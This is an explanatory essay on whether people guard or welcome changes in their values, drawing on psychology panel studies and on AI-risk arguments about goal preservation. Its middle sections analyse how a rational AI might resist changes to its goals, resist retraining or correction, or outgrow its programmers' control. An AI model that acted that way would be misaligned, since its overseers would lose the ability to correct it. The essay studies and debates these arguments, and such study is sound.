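# Whether people guard their current values or welcome change in them

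## What does it mean to guard one's values or to welcome change in them?

People's values change over their lives. Psychologists study how much they change and whether people expect the change. Philosophers ask whether anyone can sensibly choose a life that will leave them caring about different things. Both lines of work bear on what thoughtful people do when they realise that their values may change. They might try to stop the change, let it happen, or seek it out. The question also matters for AI, since some arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on the assumption that a capable agent with goals would protect those goals from change.

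Many American law students, for example, arrive hoping to work for charities or the government and then leave for corporate firms. *Drifting Law Students* (The Practice, 2018), by the legal scholar John Bliss, summarises a five-year study of one elite school that drew on 153 interviews. Eighteen of the 66 students in the study wanted a public-interest job in their first year but had taken internships at large firms by their second. To get those internships, they had to tell one recruiter after another why the work appealed to them, and some began to worry about how saying this affected them. One student, who had claimed an interest in commercial litigation and was no longer sure whether that was a lie, said, "You create a new person when you tell someone this is what I am."

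Such a student can see that a career may change what she cares about, and she takes the job even though she dislikes that prospect. It is hard to say whether she is guarding her values, partly because "what she cares about" covers several things that can change separately.

### Values, beliefs, preferences and traits

A value is something a person treats as important for its own sake and uses to guide choices, such as honesty, security or achievement. In *Basic Human Values*, the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. "Trans-situational" means that a value applies across situations, so a person who values honesty does so both at work and at home. An attitude, by contrast, is about a particular object, such as a firm or a political party. A belief is something a person takes to be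 true, and a preference ranks one option above another.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Bliss's students expected corporate lawyers to be "soulless" and found many of them likeable, so a belief changed, but nearly all of the students kept their moral reservations about the work. A student who learns that charities hire late and rarely may come to prefer the firm's offer without any change in her values. Her values have changed if, after some years, she believes the same facts about both jobs but cares less about other people's welfare and more about her own standing. A change in values need not change her preferences. A legal-aid lawyer can stay in the same post for thirty years, at first for the sake of justice and later for the pension.

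Career statistics are therefore weaker evidence about values than they seem. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* cites Robert Stover's research at the University of Denver in the late 1970s, where the share of students hoping to work in public-interest law fell from one-third to one-sixth during law school. Stover thought the students who gave up this goal eased their guilt by quickly adopting a low opinion of public-interest practice. Bliss saw much the same career shift but found that the guilt remained largely unresolved and that students distrusted their own excuses. The two studies used different methods at different schools decades apart, so both may be right about the students they covered.

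Standard rational choice theory lets new information change an agent's preferences over actions, but it treats the agent's preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli examine whether decision theory can accommodate changes in preferences over outcomes, and how to choose when one expects such changes.

A trait, which is a lasting pattern of feeling and behaviour such as sociability or anxiety, also differs from a value. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, illustrate the difference with creativity. People have the trait only if they tend to think or act creatively, but they can value creativity, and wish for more of it, without producing anything. The strongest correlation in the 60 studies they pooled was 0.61, between the trait of agreeableness and the value of benevolence. Squaring that figure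 shows that the two share a little over a third of their variation, and most pairs of traits and values had far less in common. So an anxious person can become calm and go on valuing the same things. But a value that keeps prompting the same behaviour, such as looking after younger siblings, may in time produce a trait.

### New means to an old end

A person pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Suppose the student's final goal is for immigrants to get a fair hearing, and she plans to serve it by working at a legal-aid clinic. If she then concludes that she would do more good by working at a firm and using her salary to pay for two clinic lawyers, she replaces her plan without changing her values.

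In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. He limits the argument to final goals and adds that any intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. Evidence that people happily change their plans, careers or methods therefore doesn't count against his argument.

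The two kinds of change are easy to confuse, especially for the person concerned. "I can do more good from the inside" may be a sincere judgement about means or a cover for caring less about the end. One check is to ask how she would react if the new means didn't work. If the clinic lawyers never materialise and she doesn't much mind, she no longer holds the end. Means can also become ends, and it is a change of values when someone who earns money to clear a debt comes to want money for its own sake.

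The psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose work shaped Schwartz's, divided values into "terminal" and "instrumental" ones. Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that Rokeach's instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage. The term can mislead, because a person may prize courage for its own sake and not just as a means to something else. Schwartz reports that the division made no substantive difference in his own research.

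Bostrom grants that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. This points to another way people can seem to change their values without doing so. Someone who discovers at forty that she never cared about prestige has changed a belief about her values, but the values themselves may have been the same all along. It would be hard to tell these two kinds of change apart with a questionnaire.

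### Desires about desires

People also have views about what they want. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, built a theory of personhood on this fact. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Philosophers call desires of the second order and above "higher-order". Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. When a person wants a desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

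Frankfurt compares two addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he does, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving and perhaps conflicting desires, but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt considers only the unwilling addict a person in the full sense.

The idea explains how someone can favor or oppose a change in their values before it happens. A law student may want to keep caring about the clients she came to law school to serve, or may want to care less about her parents' approval. Bostrom includes a similar case in his list of exceptions to goal preservation. One of an agent's final goals might be to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion, and this present goal would give it a reason to change.

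Higher-order desires leave some questions open. Teaching notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's paper raise the questions of why one should stop at the second order and whether a person's second-order desires are always what she really wants. A student may wish she were more ambitious only because her classmates are. Higher-order desires are also present desires, and a career can change them along with the rest. The partner who no longer cares about immigrants may no longer wish that she did.

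### Schwartz's ten values

Most of the research on value change uses Schwartz's list of values. He derived it from three things every human group has to manage: people's biological needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival and welfare. The values are arranged in a circle, and the table lists them in that order, so the last row is next to the first on the circle.

| Value | What it aims at | Broader group |
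|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
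| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

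Neighbouring values on the circle rest on similar motives, while opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to frustrate the other. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz cites support for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values.

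Researchers usually measure people's values in one of two ways. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read about a person who cares about, say, being rich, and rate how similar they are to that person.

People's behaviour depends on how important a value is to them relative to competing values. In one of Schwartz's studies, 90 people in Israel could give up a little money so that a partner would receive much more. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% did so. In each of the other groups, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did.

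A change of values is therefore usually a shift in the importance of values a person already holds. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define it as a change in a value's importance, which shows up as a different rating or rank on a questionnaire. They cite a comparison of matched groups of Finnish students before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Security was more important to the group surveyed after the attacks and stimulation was less important, as the circle would predict. Presumably most of the students surveyed before the attacks already placed some value on safety.

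The table's label "openness to change" means a liking for novelty and independence, and "conservation" means a liking for order and custom. Neither term describes how people feel about change in their own values. For example, an adventurous person may dread coming to prefer a quiet life, and a devout person may pray to become more devout.

### Five attitudes to a future change

In *Opting*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit contrasted deliberately making a decision that will transform oneself with converting and with drifting. A finer division into five attitudes helps sort the evidence. Imagine that two firms offer the law student the same job at the same salary. Ten years at Firm A would leave her values as they are, while ten years at Firm B would change them.

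If she does not foresee the change, she sees no reason to prefer one firm to another and does not plan for becoming different. Asked what will matter to her in ten years, she describes what matters to her now. Researchers can test directly whether people foresee such changes. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020), 934 people across four studies rated the importance of their values in the past, the present and the future. Ratings like these show only what people expect. A student who gives wealth a higher score for the future may look forward to that change or dread it.

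She may foresee the change and be indifferent to it. She predicts that her values would change at Firm B, but she wouldn't give up a day's pay to choose one firm over the other. The evidence would be that she predicts the change and makes the same choices whether or not they lead to it.

Someone who accepts a change in her values, unlike someone who is indifferent to it, gives the change some weight in her decision. She might prefer Firm A, but if only Firm B is hiring, she takes the job knowing how it will change her and doesn't try to prevent the change. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. To show that a person accepted a change, researchers need evidence that she predicted it correctly, had a real chance to decline it, and did not later try to undo it. A person can meet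 all three conditions and still regret the change.

Someone who seeks a change in her values might take a pay cut to work at a firm where she expects to gain new ones, and would lose interest if the job came without them. Some people volunteer at a hospice to become more compassionate. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the longer effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully hold "aspiration". A migrant who moves for the wages and ends up with the new country's values has not sought them, even if she is pleased afterwards.

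Finally, she may act to prevent the change. She may give up money to work at Firm A, turn Firm B down, or join Firm B but sign over part of her future salary to the cause she is afraid of forgetting. Both what she gives up and why she does it matter as evidence that she is guarding her values, since many people refuse corporate jobs because of the hours.

A person can hold several of these attitudes at once towards different changes, hoping to become more patient and determined to stay honest. Real choices also mix motives. Most of Bliss's students said they would go back to public-interest work after a few years, which sounds like a precaution against change, though saying so committed them to nothing. In a national study of American lawyers that Bliss cites, 7.2% of those at the largest firms three years after graduation were in public-interest settings by their twelfth year. But many in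 that group never meant to leave, and those who did may have stayed because of a mortgage rather than because their values had changed. The students probably accepted what the job might do to them reluctantly, rather than welcoming it. They described a rushed decision, made with little information and for fear of ending up with no job at all.

### Why failing to expect change is not resistance

People have reason to guard their values only if they think those values might change. The student who signs away part of her salary, for example, does it because she thinks she may stop caring. If most people predict little change in themselves, that would suggest that most people are not guarding their values.

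Bardi and Goodwin's account of how values change supports the same conclusion. On what they call the automatic route, a person's surroundings repeatedly bring certain values to mind without the person noticing. They imagine a newcomer from a collectivist country whose flatmate invites her to a spa. The invitation, in the local language, makes her think of enjoyment when she might otherwise have thought of the expense, and enough such moments can shift her priorities permanently. She puts up little resistance because she doesn't know her values are being influenced. On the effortful route, something makes her think about a value and question it, so she is aware that it might change and can resist.

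Stability is weak evidence of guarding for a related reason. Bardi and Goodwin describe values as stable by default, because people rarely examine them and tend to forget or reinterpret events that don't fit. In experiments they review, asking people to write down reasons for their values changed some of those values, but not the ones people already had good arguments for. Even someone who defends honesty against an argument may simply think the argument is bad, and may have no general wish to keep her values from changing.

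The opposite mistake is also possible, because some people may predict no change as a way of resisting it, since they can't bear to think about it. Their forecasts alone can't distinguish them from people who have never considered the matter. Researchers could test this better by telling both groups that a change is likely, offering them an easy way to avoid it, and recording who takes it.

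## Why would a rational agent protect its goals from change?

A law student may take a job even though she expects it to change her values. Several writers on AI risk think that a capable AI system in her position would nearly always act to prevent the change, because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep it. They intend the argument to apply to any agent that is good at getting what it wants. If they are right, people who welcome changes in their values are either making a mistake or differ in some way from the agents the argument describes.

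### From self-improvement to goal preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. Omohundro started from self-improvement, explaining in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that most systems would want to make their own software more efficient because they would benefit from then on. But a rewrite that subtly changed a system's goals would do equally lasting damage, judged by its current goals. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

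He also argued that such a system would come to act as if it had a utility function. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever without ending up better off by her own standards, and other people can exploit her preferences to take her money. A system that searched itself for such weaknesses would remove them, and would then behave as if it were maximising a single consistent utility function.

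Omohundro called goal preservation a "drive", which in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most things they want, but nobody has a drive to file tax returns. He thinks an agent would protect its goals for that sort of reason. His version of the argument does not depend on self-improvement, and goes roughly like this:

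1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It predicts what each available action would lead to, and ranks the results by the goal it has now.
3. If its final goal changes, it will spend its later efforts on something else.
4. Those efforts will usually do less for its present goal than efforts aimed at that goal would have done.
5. So, judging by its present goal, it has a reason to prevent the change.

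Bostrom considers an agent's reason to protect its goals in a sense more basic than its reason to survive. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular copy to keep running, as long as some copy is still working towards the goal.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Mahatma Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and can see that he would kill if he took it. He would refuse even if the pill's maker truthfully promised that he would enjoy his new life and never regret the change, because when he decides, he still judges futures by whether people get killed in them.

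Around 2006 Yudkowsky used the example of a similar pill to answer people who thought friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough system could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to do so. Goal preservation therefore helps if designers get a system's goals right, but it is a problem if they get them slightly wrong, because the system would resist correction.

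Gandhi is an unusually favourable case for this argument. He believes that killing is wrong and might refuse the pill for that reason alone, but the argument has to work for an agent that only wants paperclips. The pill also reverses his goal, but he might well accept one that made him a little fonder of chess.

### One hundred lives or ten

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to save lives, and it expects to save 100 if it keeps this goal. If it came to care only about preserving old buildings, it would expect to save 10, more or less by accident. The agent therefore refuses the change unless making it would save more than 90 additional lives. For example, a donor might offer to fund a hospital if the agent changes its goal. The agent accepts if the hospital would save 95 people, for a total of 105, but refuses if it would save 80, for a total of 90. In both cases, the agent ignores how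 satisfied it would later be with the buildings.

The threshold depends on how much the two goals overlap. An agent that came to value old buildings *as well as* lives might still expect to save 97 people, so an offer worth four lives would be enough.

Resisting change also takes resources. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone will change the agent's goal, precautions that removed the risk would save nine lives on average, so the agent should not spend resources on them that could save twelve. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues more generally that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail.

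### What the argument assumes

The life-saving agent's goal is about the world and extends into the future. An agent that wants only to win its current chess game loses nothing if its goal changes after the game ends. Goals about the agent's own internal state cause a different problem. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is to make the number in the register as large as possible, the robot can increase the number directly without playing chess.

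Whether an agent protects its goals also depends on which goals it uses to judge the future. An agent will protect its current goals if it maximises the expected total value of all future states as judged by those goals, and takes into account that its actions can change them. If it instead judges each future state by the goals it has at that time, it does best by adopting a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. An agent that judges the future by its current goals but overlooks how its actions affect them may change them without noticing any loss.

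*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, sets out the conditions under which an agent would protect its goals. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to predict which of its actions would alter that function. Early advanced systems might well fail to predict this and change their goals by accident, because keeping goals stable is technically hard. The agent must also be able to prevent the change, and doing so must sacrifice less than the agent expects to lose from the change. For example, a system may have every reason to resist retraining but no way to stop its engineers.

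Omohundro's appeal to consistency also doesn't explain why a system would settle on one lasting goal in the first place. An agent can have consistent preferences on Monday and different, equally consistent ones on Tuesday. One answer from the forum debates uses the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has reason to get rid of human Alice. Both lose by undoing each other's work every month, so both might prefer to merge into one agent with a compromise goal. This gives a changeable agent a reason to become stable, provided its phases conflict this sharply. A woman who loved jazz at twenty and gardening at fifty has much less reason to seek such a compromise.

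### When the present goal favours a change

Besides the wish to become compassionate, Bostrom gives three reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. If others can inspect those goals, the agent may make keeping its promises a final goal so that they will trust it and deal with it. It may also change its goals to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about them. And if part of its utility function takes a lot of memory to store and will almost never apply, the agent may delete that part.

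In a related case that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict may add a desire for retribution to its utility function, even retribution that would badly harm the agent itself. It then reveals this to its opponents, and the threat is credible because the agent really has the desire. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) deals with agents under pressure. A chess robot would resist learning to value checkers, since it would then play less chess. A system that had become very poor, however, might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Similarly, an agent that expects to save ten lives with a new goal, and none if its owners shut it down, will take the new goal.

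A change of this kind can outlast the reason for it. Suppose a paperclip-making AI truly comes to care about people because its programmers will otherwise switch it off. Years later it is powerful enough to ignore the programmers, but it no longer has its old goal, which would now favour turning everyone into paperclips.

In all of these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goal, so they don't refute Bostrom's reasoning. They do make it harder to predict what an agent will do, since a reason to prevent a change can be outweighed by a better reason to accept it. Gallow tried to work out how often that would happen. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that observers know nothing about her desires, so they should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. It is easy to construct cases in which she should change her goal. For example, if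 Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible, and each press gives her a new goal, then the best way to serve her current goal is to change it.

But in a simpler choice, Sia can either keep her desires and then pick *a* or *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to pick *a*. If she cares only about *a* and *b*, changing her desires makes no difference when she already prefers *a* and leaves her worse off when she prefers *b*. Gallow also lets her care about whether her desires change, so "*a* after a change" may appeal to her more than "*a* without one". Keeping her desires then gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a single fixed one, and Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If her liking for each of the three outcomes comes from the same distribution, the probability is two in three.

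Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. But he can't say which decisions a real system would face, so his figure of two in three applies only to a toy problem. It is also well below "almost all", because Sia is allowed to have random desires about her own desires. Nobody knows how common such desires would be in real agents.

### The timing problem

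In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who think rationality does require goal preservation usually also hold that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, however pointless. These people therefore can't say that abandoning a goal is irrational because the goal is worth having, and have to rely on means-rationality alone.

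Means-rationality concerns only the goals an agent currently has. Ronya, for example, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a friend's offer of cake on Tuesday. She did not turn down any cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal of eating it. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent like Ronya never fails to take a required means to a goal it currently has.

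Everyday judgements give this some support. A woman who intends to become a doctor but refuses to study is being inconsistent, and she can fix that by studying or by giving up the goal. Philosophers who hold a "wide-scope" view think either remedy meets the demands of rationality. Similarly, the law student from Bliss's study who becomes a partner and stops caring about immigrants may be open to other criticism, but she isn't neglecting a goal she still has.

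Southan and his co-authors claim only that an AI system that dropped its goals would not be irrational, so nobody can rule this out just by assuming that the system is rational. They do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals. In online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. Believers in goal preservation also can't defend their view by appealing to the agent's welfare. A person who gives up a goal may be worse off, but an AI system may have no welfare to lose, and Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument to cover such systems too.

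### Is the mistake in the decision to give up the goal?

Several critics in the forum discussions thought that the agent goes wrong earlier, when it decides to let the goal go. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she neglects none of her goals by leaving it unfinished. But when she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to press it to get one.

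Southan and colleagues anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They accept that people are normally irrational if they deprive themselves of the means to their goals, as Marian would be if she threw out her paint. They make an exception when the means she gives up is the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted, she no longer wants it blue.

That exception is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, and whether Marian did that depends on what she chose on the first day, not on when the failure occurs. Her goal is also about the wall, so judged by that goal, abandoning it is as bad as throwing out the paint. If she hired a painter before she lost interest, the wall would turn blue and she would have got what she wanted on the first day, even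 though she no longer cared.

Southan answered that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it no longer has that goal by then. This is true of some goals. Ronya presumably wants cake only on days when she feels like cake, so she loses nothing in a future where she neither wants it nor gets it. (Southan himself said that cake was not the best case.) But few parents want their children to be safe only while they, the parents, still want it. The delay objection succeeds for goals like the parents', including the life-saving agent's.

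Other critics suspected the paper of assuming a very short-sighted agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only one step ahead will be indifferent between them, while one that counts paperclips over its whole existence will avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan replied that the paper is about what rationality permits, not about any particular utility function. That is a fair description of the paper, but Omohundro and Bostrom were trying to predict behaviour, which depends heavily on which outcomes the agent counts.

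Southan and one critic also disagreed about what counts as a goal. The critic argued that a goal nobody minds losing is hardly a goal, just as an employee who says her goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying to her boss. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. He thinks a machine without feelings might have such ends without caring about them the way Gandhi cares about not committing murder. An AI with such shallow goals might be safer, but he had not considered how anyone would build one.

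Marian might have been irrational over the two days even if she did nothing irrational at any single moment. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou (2023) examines Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being so at any moment within it. Someone who keeps putting off writing a book may lose nothing by any one day's delay and still end up with no book. So the timing problem, which relies on there being no moment when Marian was irrational, doesn't settle whether she was irrational over the two days.

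In the discussion, one critic proposed replacing the claim about all rational agents with a weaker one, that AI systems will plausibly judge the whole future by their present goals. He argued that humans roughly do this, that current AI models seem to do it a bit too, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, though he pointed out that it needs more assumptions and covers fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom might have liked. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it rests partly on the premise that humans roughly judge the future this way, which may be false.

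### An agent that is unsure of its goals

An agent that is unsure what its final goal is may gain by revising it. Suppose it has two candidates and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Acting on the right one would achieve 100 units of what matters, and acting on the wrong one would achieve 10. If the agent picks one and guards it from change, it will achieve 55 on average. If it first finds out which is right, it will achieve 100, minus whatever the inquiry uses up. The inquiry is therefore worthwhile if it uses up less than 45 units.

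The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed building AI systems that try to do what humans want, while treating what humans want as something they have to learn. Such a system might put a 95% probability on fetching someone a coffee being mildly good, and 5% on it being catastrophic because the system has badly misunderstood people. It would then not fetch the coffee and would look for a safe way to learn more.

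This system revises only its beliefs about what humans want and keeps the goal of doing it. It would welcome correction from its users, but it would have the usual reason to resist anyone who tried to make it stop caring what they want. Gandhi could combine the two attitudes as well. He could welcome an argument that strict non-violence sometimes gets people killed, because it might teach him something about his own values, and still refuse the pill, which would teach him nothing.

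Some participants in these debates doubt that a learning system would have a single fixed goal. They think it would pick up many values suited to the situations it has met, and that new situations would give it a use for new ones. Suppose a woman with ordinary rules against stealing and killing finds that they don't help her choose between charities. She considers utilitarianism, the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible. It helps her choose a charity, but it also has implications for stealing and killing that she finds unacceptable, so she restricts it, amends it or drops it. Amending her values is useful to her, and she uses the values she already has to decide how far to go. If they are right, many capable agents would have reason to amend their values, though these agents would try to distort their existing values as little as possible.

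A more radical suggestion is that an intelligent system would notice that its goals came from its designers and see no reason to keep them. The usual reply is that the origin of a goal matters only to an agent that already wants goals of its own making, which an agent that wants only paperclips does not. This reply works for a pure maximiser, but it is weaker for an agent that is confused about its goals, as people often are, and has to work them out by something like philosophical reflection. Telling such an agent to preserve its final goals gives it little guidance, because it doesn't yet know which of its present inclinations are final goals.

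## How much do adults' values change, and do people notice?

Many theorists have assumed that adults' values hardly change. On the "impressionable years" view, people settle on their values by early adulthood and keep them, so a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones. If that were right, the law student would have little reason to worry that Firm B would change her values once she was past her twenties.

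To find out how much people's values change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over years. Comparing people of different ages isn't enough. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on an online survey of 80,814 people in which older respondents cared more about stability and younger ones more about novelty and personal success. But today's 60-year-olds grew up in a different world and may have had the same values at 20.

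### The same people, decades later

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two German panel studies. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The other covered 7,833 members of the general population, born in roughly the same years, who gave 19,566 sets of answers between 1990 and 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45.

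The table shows the average changes in standard deviations, based on how much people in each panel differed from one another at the start. The general-population figures are for people without tertiary education, who made up two-thirds of that panel.

| Broad group of values | Activists, 18 years | General population, 26 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | up 0.38 | up 0.56 |
| Self-transcendence | up 0.19 | up 0.31 |
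| Self-enhancement | down 0.15 | down 0.73 |
| Openness to change | fell, then recovered | down 0.73 |

A rise of 0.38 means that the average activist at 46 cared more about order, politeness and tradition than roughly 65% of the group had at 28. That is a noticeable change, but not a dramatic one. The changes in the general population are larger partly because that panel started with younger people, and most of the change came between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

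The second column also needs careful interpretation. The general survey did not use Schwartz's questions. It measured conservation by how important respondents said it was to have a happy relationship and to have children. People in their forties may rate children highly because they have some, rather than because they have come to value order more. Most respondents also answered only two or three times, and just 22% gave answers spanning the whole period.

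On average, the activists came to care more about conservation, but their individual trends varied so much that, if those trends follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the group came to care less about it.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands for twelve years. It ranked each person's values by importance in 2008 and again in 2020, then measured how well the two rankings matched, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. The average was 0.61. It was lowest, at 0.48, for people born between 1980 and 1992, who came to care more about security and other people's welfare and less about power and excitement. The importance of achievement, conformity and pleasure barely changed in any generation. Younger generations valued pleasure much more than older ones did, so a single survey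 would have suggested, contrary to these results, that people value it less as they age.

Leijen and colleagues concluded that differences between generations matter more than ageing. However, they included only people who had answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of the original panel, and only 106 of these belonged to the youngest generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel with looser entry rules (10,860 people) and found few differences between birth cohorts. The two teams disagree about how much of the age gap comes from growing older, but they agree that individuals' values change and that younger adults' values change most.

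Studies over shorter periods find less change. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found that the values of 3,962 New Zealanders were highly stable over three years. Older respondents placed more weight on conservation than younger ones, but according to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, individual respondents became less conservative during the study, so comparing age groups can apparently suggest the wrong direction of change.

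### Lasting change or passing mood?

Suppose a survey asks a woman three times, two years apart, whether the courts are too lenient. She says no the first time and yes the second. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should be more likely to match her second than her first. If she has a settled opinion and her second answer came from a passing mood or a careless tick, her first answer should predict her third just as well as her second does.

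Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this idea on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The results were mixed, but they fitted the view that people have settled opinions somewhat better than the view that people keep updating them. Much of the apparent change from one interview to the next did not last.

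The European panels show similar signs. More than 40% of the variation in the German activists' answers came from the same people answering differently at different times, but steady individual trends accounted for only about 3% to 5.5%. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between people's ratings of a value in 2008 and their later ratings averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the mismatch therefore appeared within the first year, and it probably reflects noise in the answers. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a crude estimate of about 0.83 for the real correlation over the other eleven years, which is consistent with some lasting change but not a great deal.

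The long-term trends may still be real. The American panels lasted only four years each, and in that time the activists' rising regard for conservation would have amounted to about a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale, which is too little to detect reliably. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes this objection to the earlier work, and finds small but lasting changes in six longer panels. Kiley and Vaisey's questions were also mostly about attitudes, which may not behave like values. Most likely, values hold steady from year to year, despite a lot of noise in people's answers, and change slowly over decades.

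### Which values move together

When one value becomes more important to someone, their other values tend to change too. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues measured values twice in each of four groups: 811 teenagers in and around Germany, two sets of British students, and 135 Australian adults. They subtracted each person's first scores from their second and looked at which changes went together. Values next to each other on Schwartz's circle tended to rise or fall together, while those on opposite sides tended to move in opposite directions. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) found the same pattern in young adults over eight years.

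The proposed explanation is that people find it uncomfortable when two opposed values both become more important to them. An employee who has come to care more about both obedience and independence will feel torn each time her boss asks for something objectionable, and after enough of these conflicts she will come to care less about one of them. Research on children fits this explanation. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found in 13 samples that the less a child's values followed the usual circular pattern, the more those values later changed.

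This pattern may partly reflect the scoring, because three of the four studies measured each value relative to the person's average, so a rise in one value had to be balanced by a fall elsewhere. But the scoring did not require the fall to be on the opposite side of the circle, and the Australian study, which used a different method, gave a broadly similar result. The pattern is still loose, since the circle's two dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in how people changed.

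People who want to guard a value may overlook a threat to it that looks harmless. For example, a lawyer who watches for any loss of interest in her clients may see no danger in enjoying her first promotion. But if achievement and status become more important to her, her concern for others will tend to decline.

The Australians also reported events in their lives during the two years between surveys. A standard checklist gave each event points, from 20 for changing schools to 100 for the death of a spouse. People with higher totals changed their values more, and age had a weaker effect. But the correlation with the totals was 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the differences in how much people changed, and the sample was small. The totals also did not predict which way anyone's values would change.

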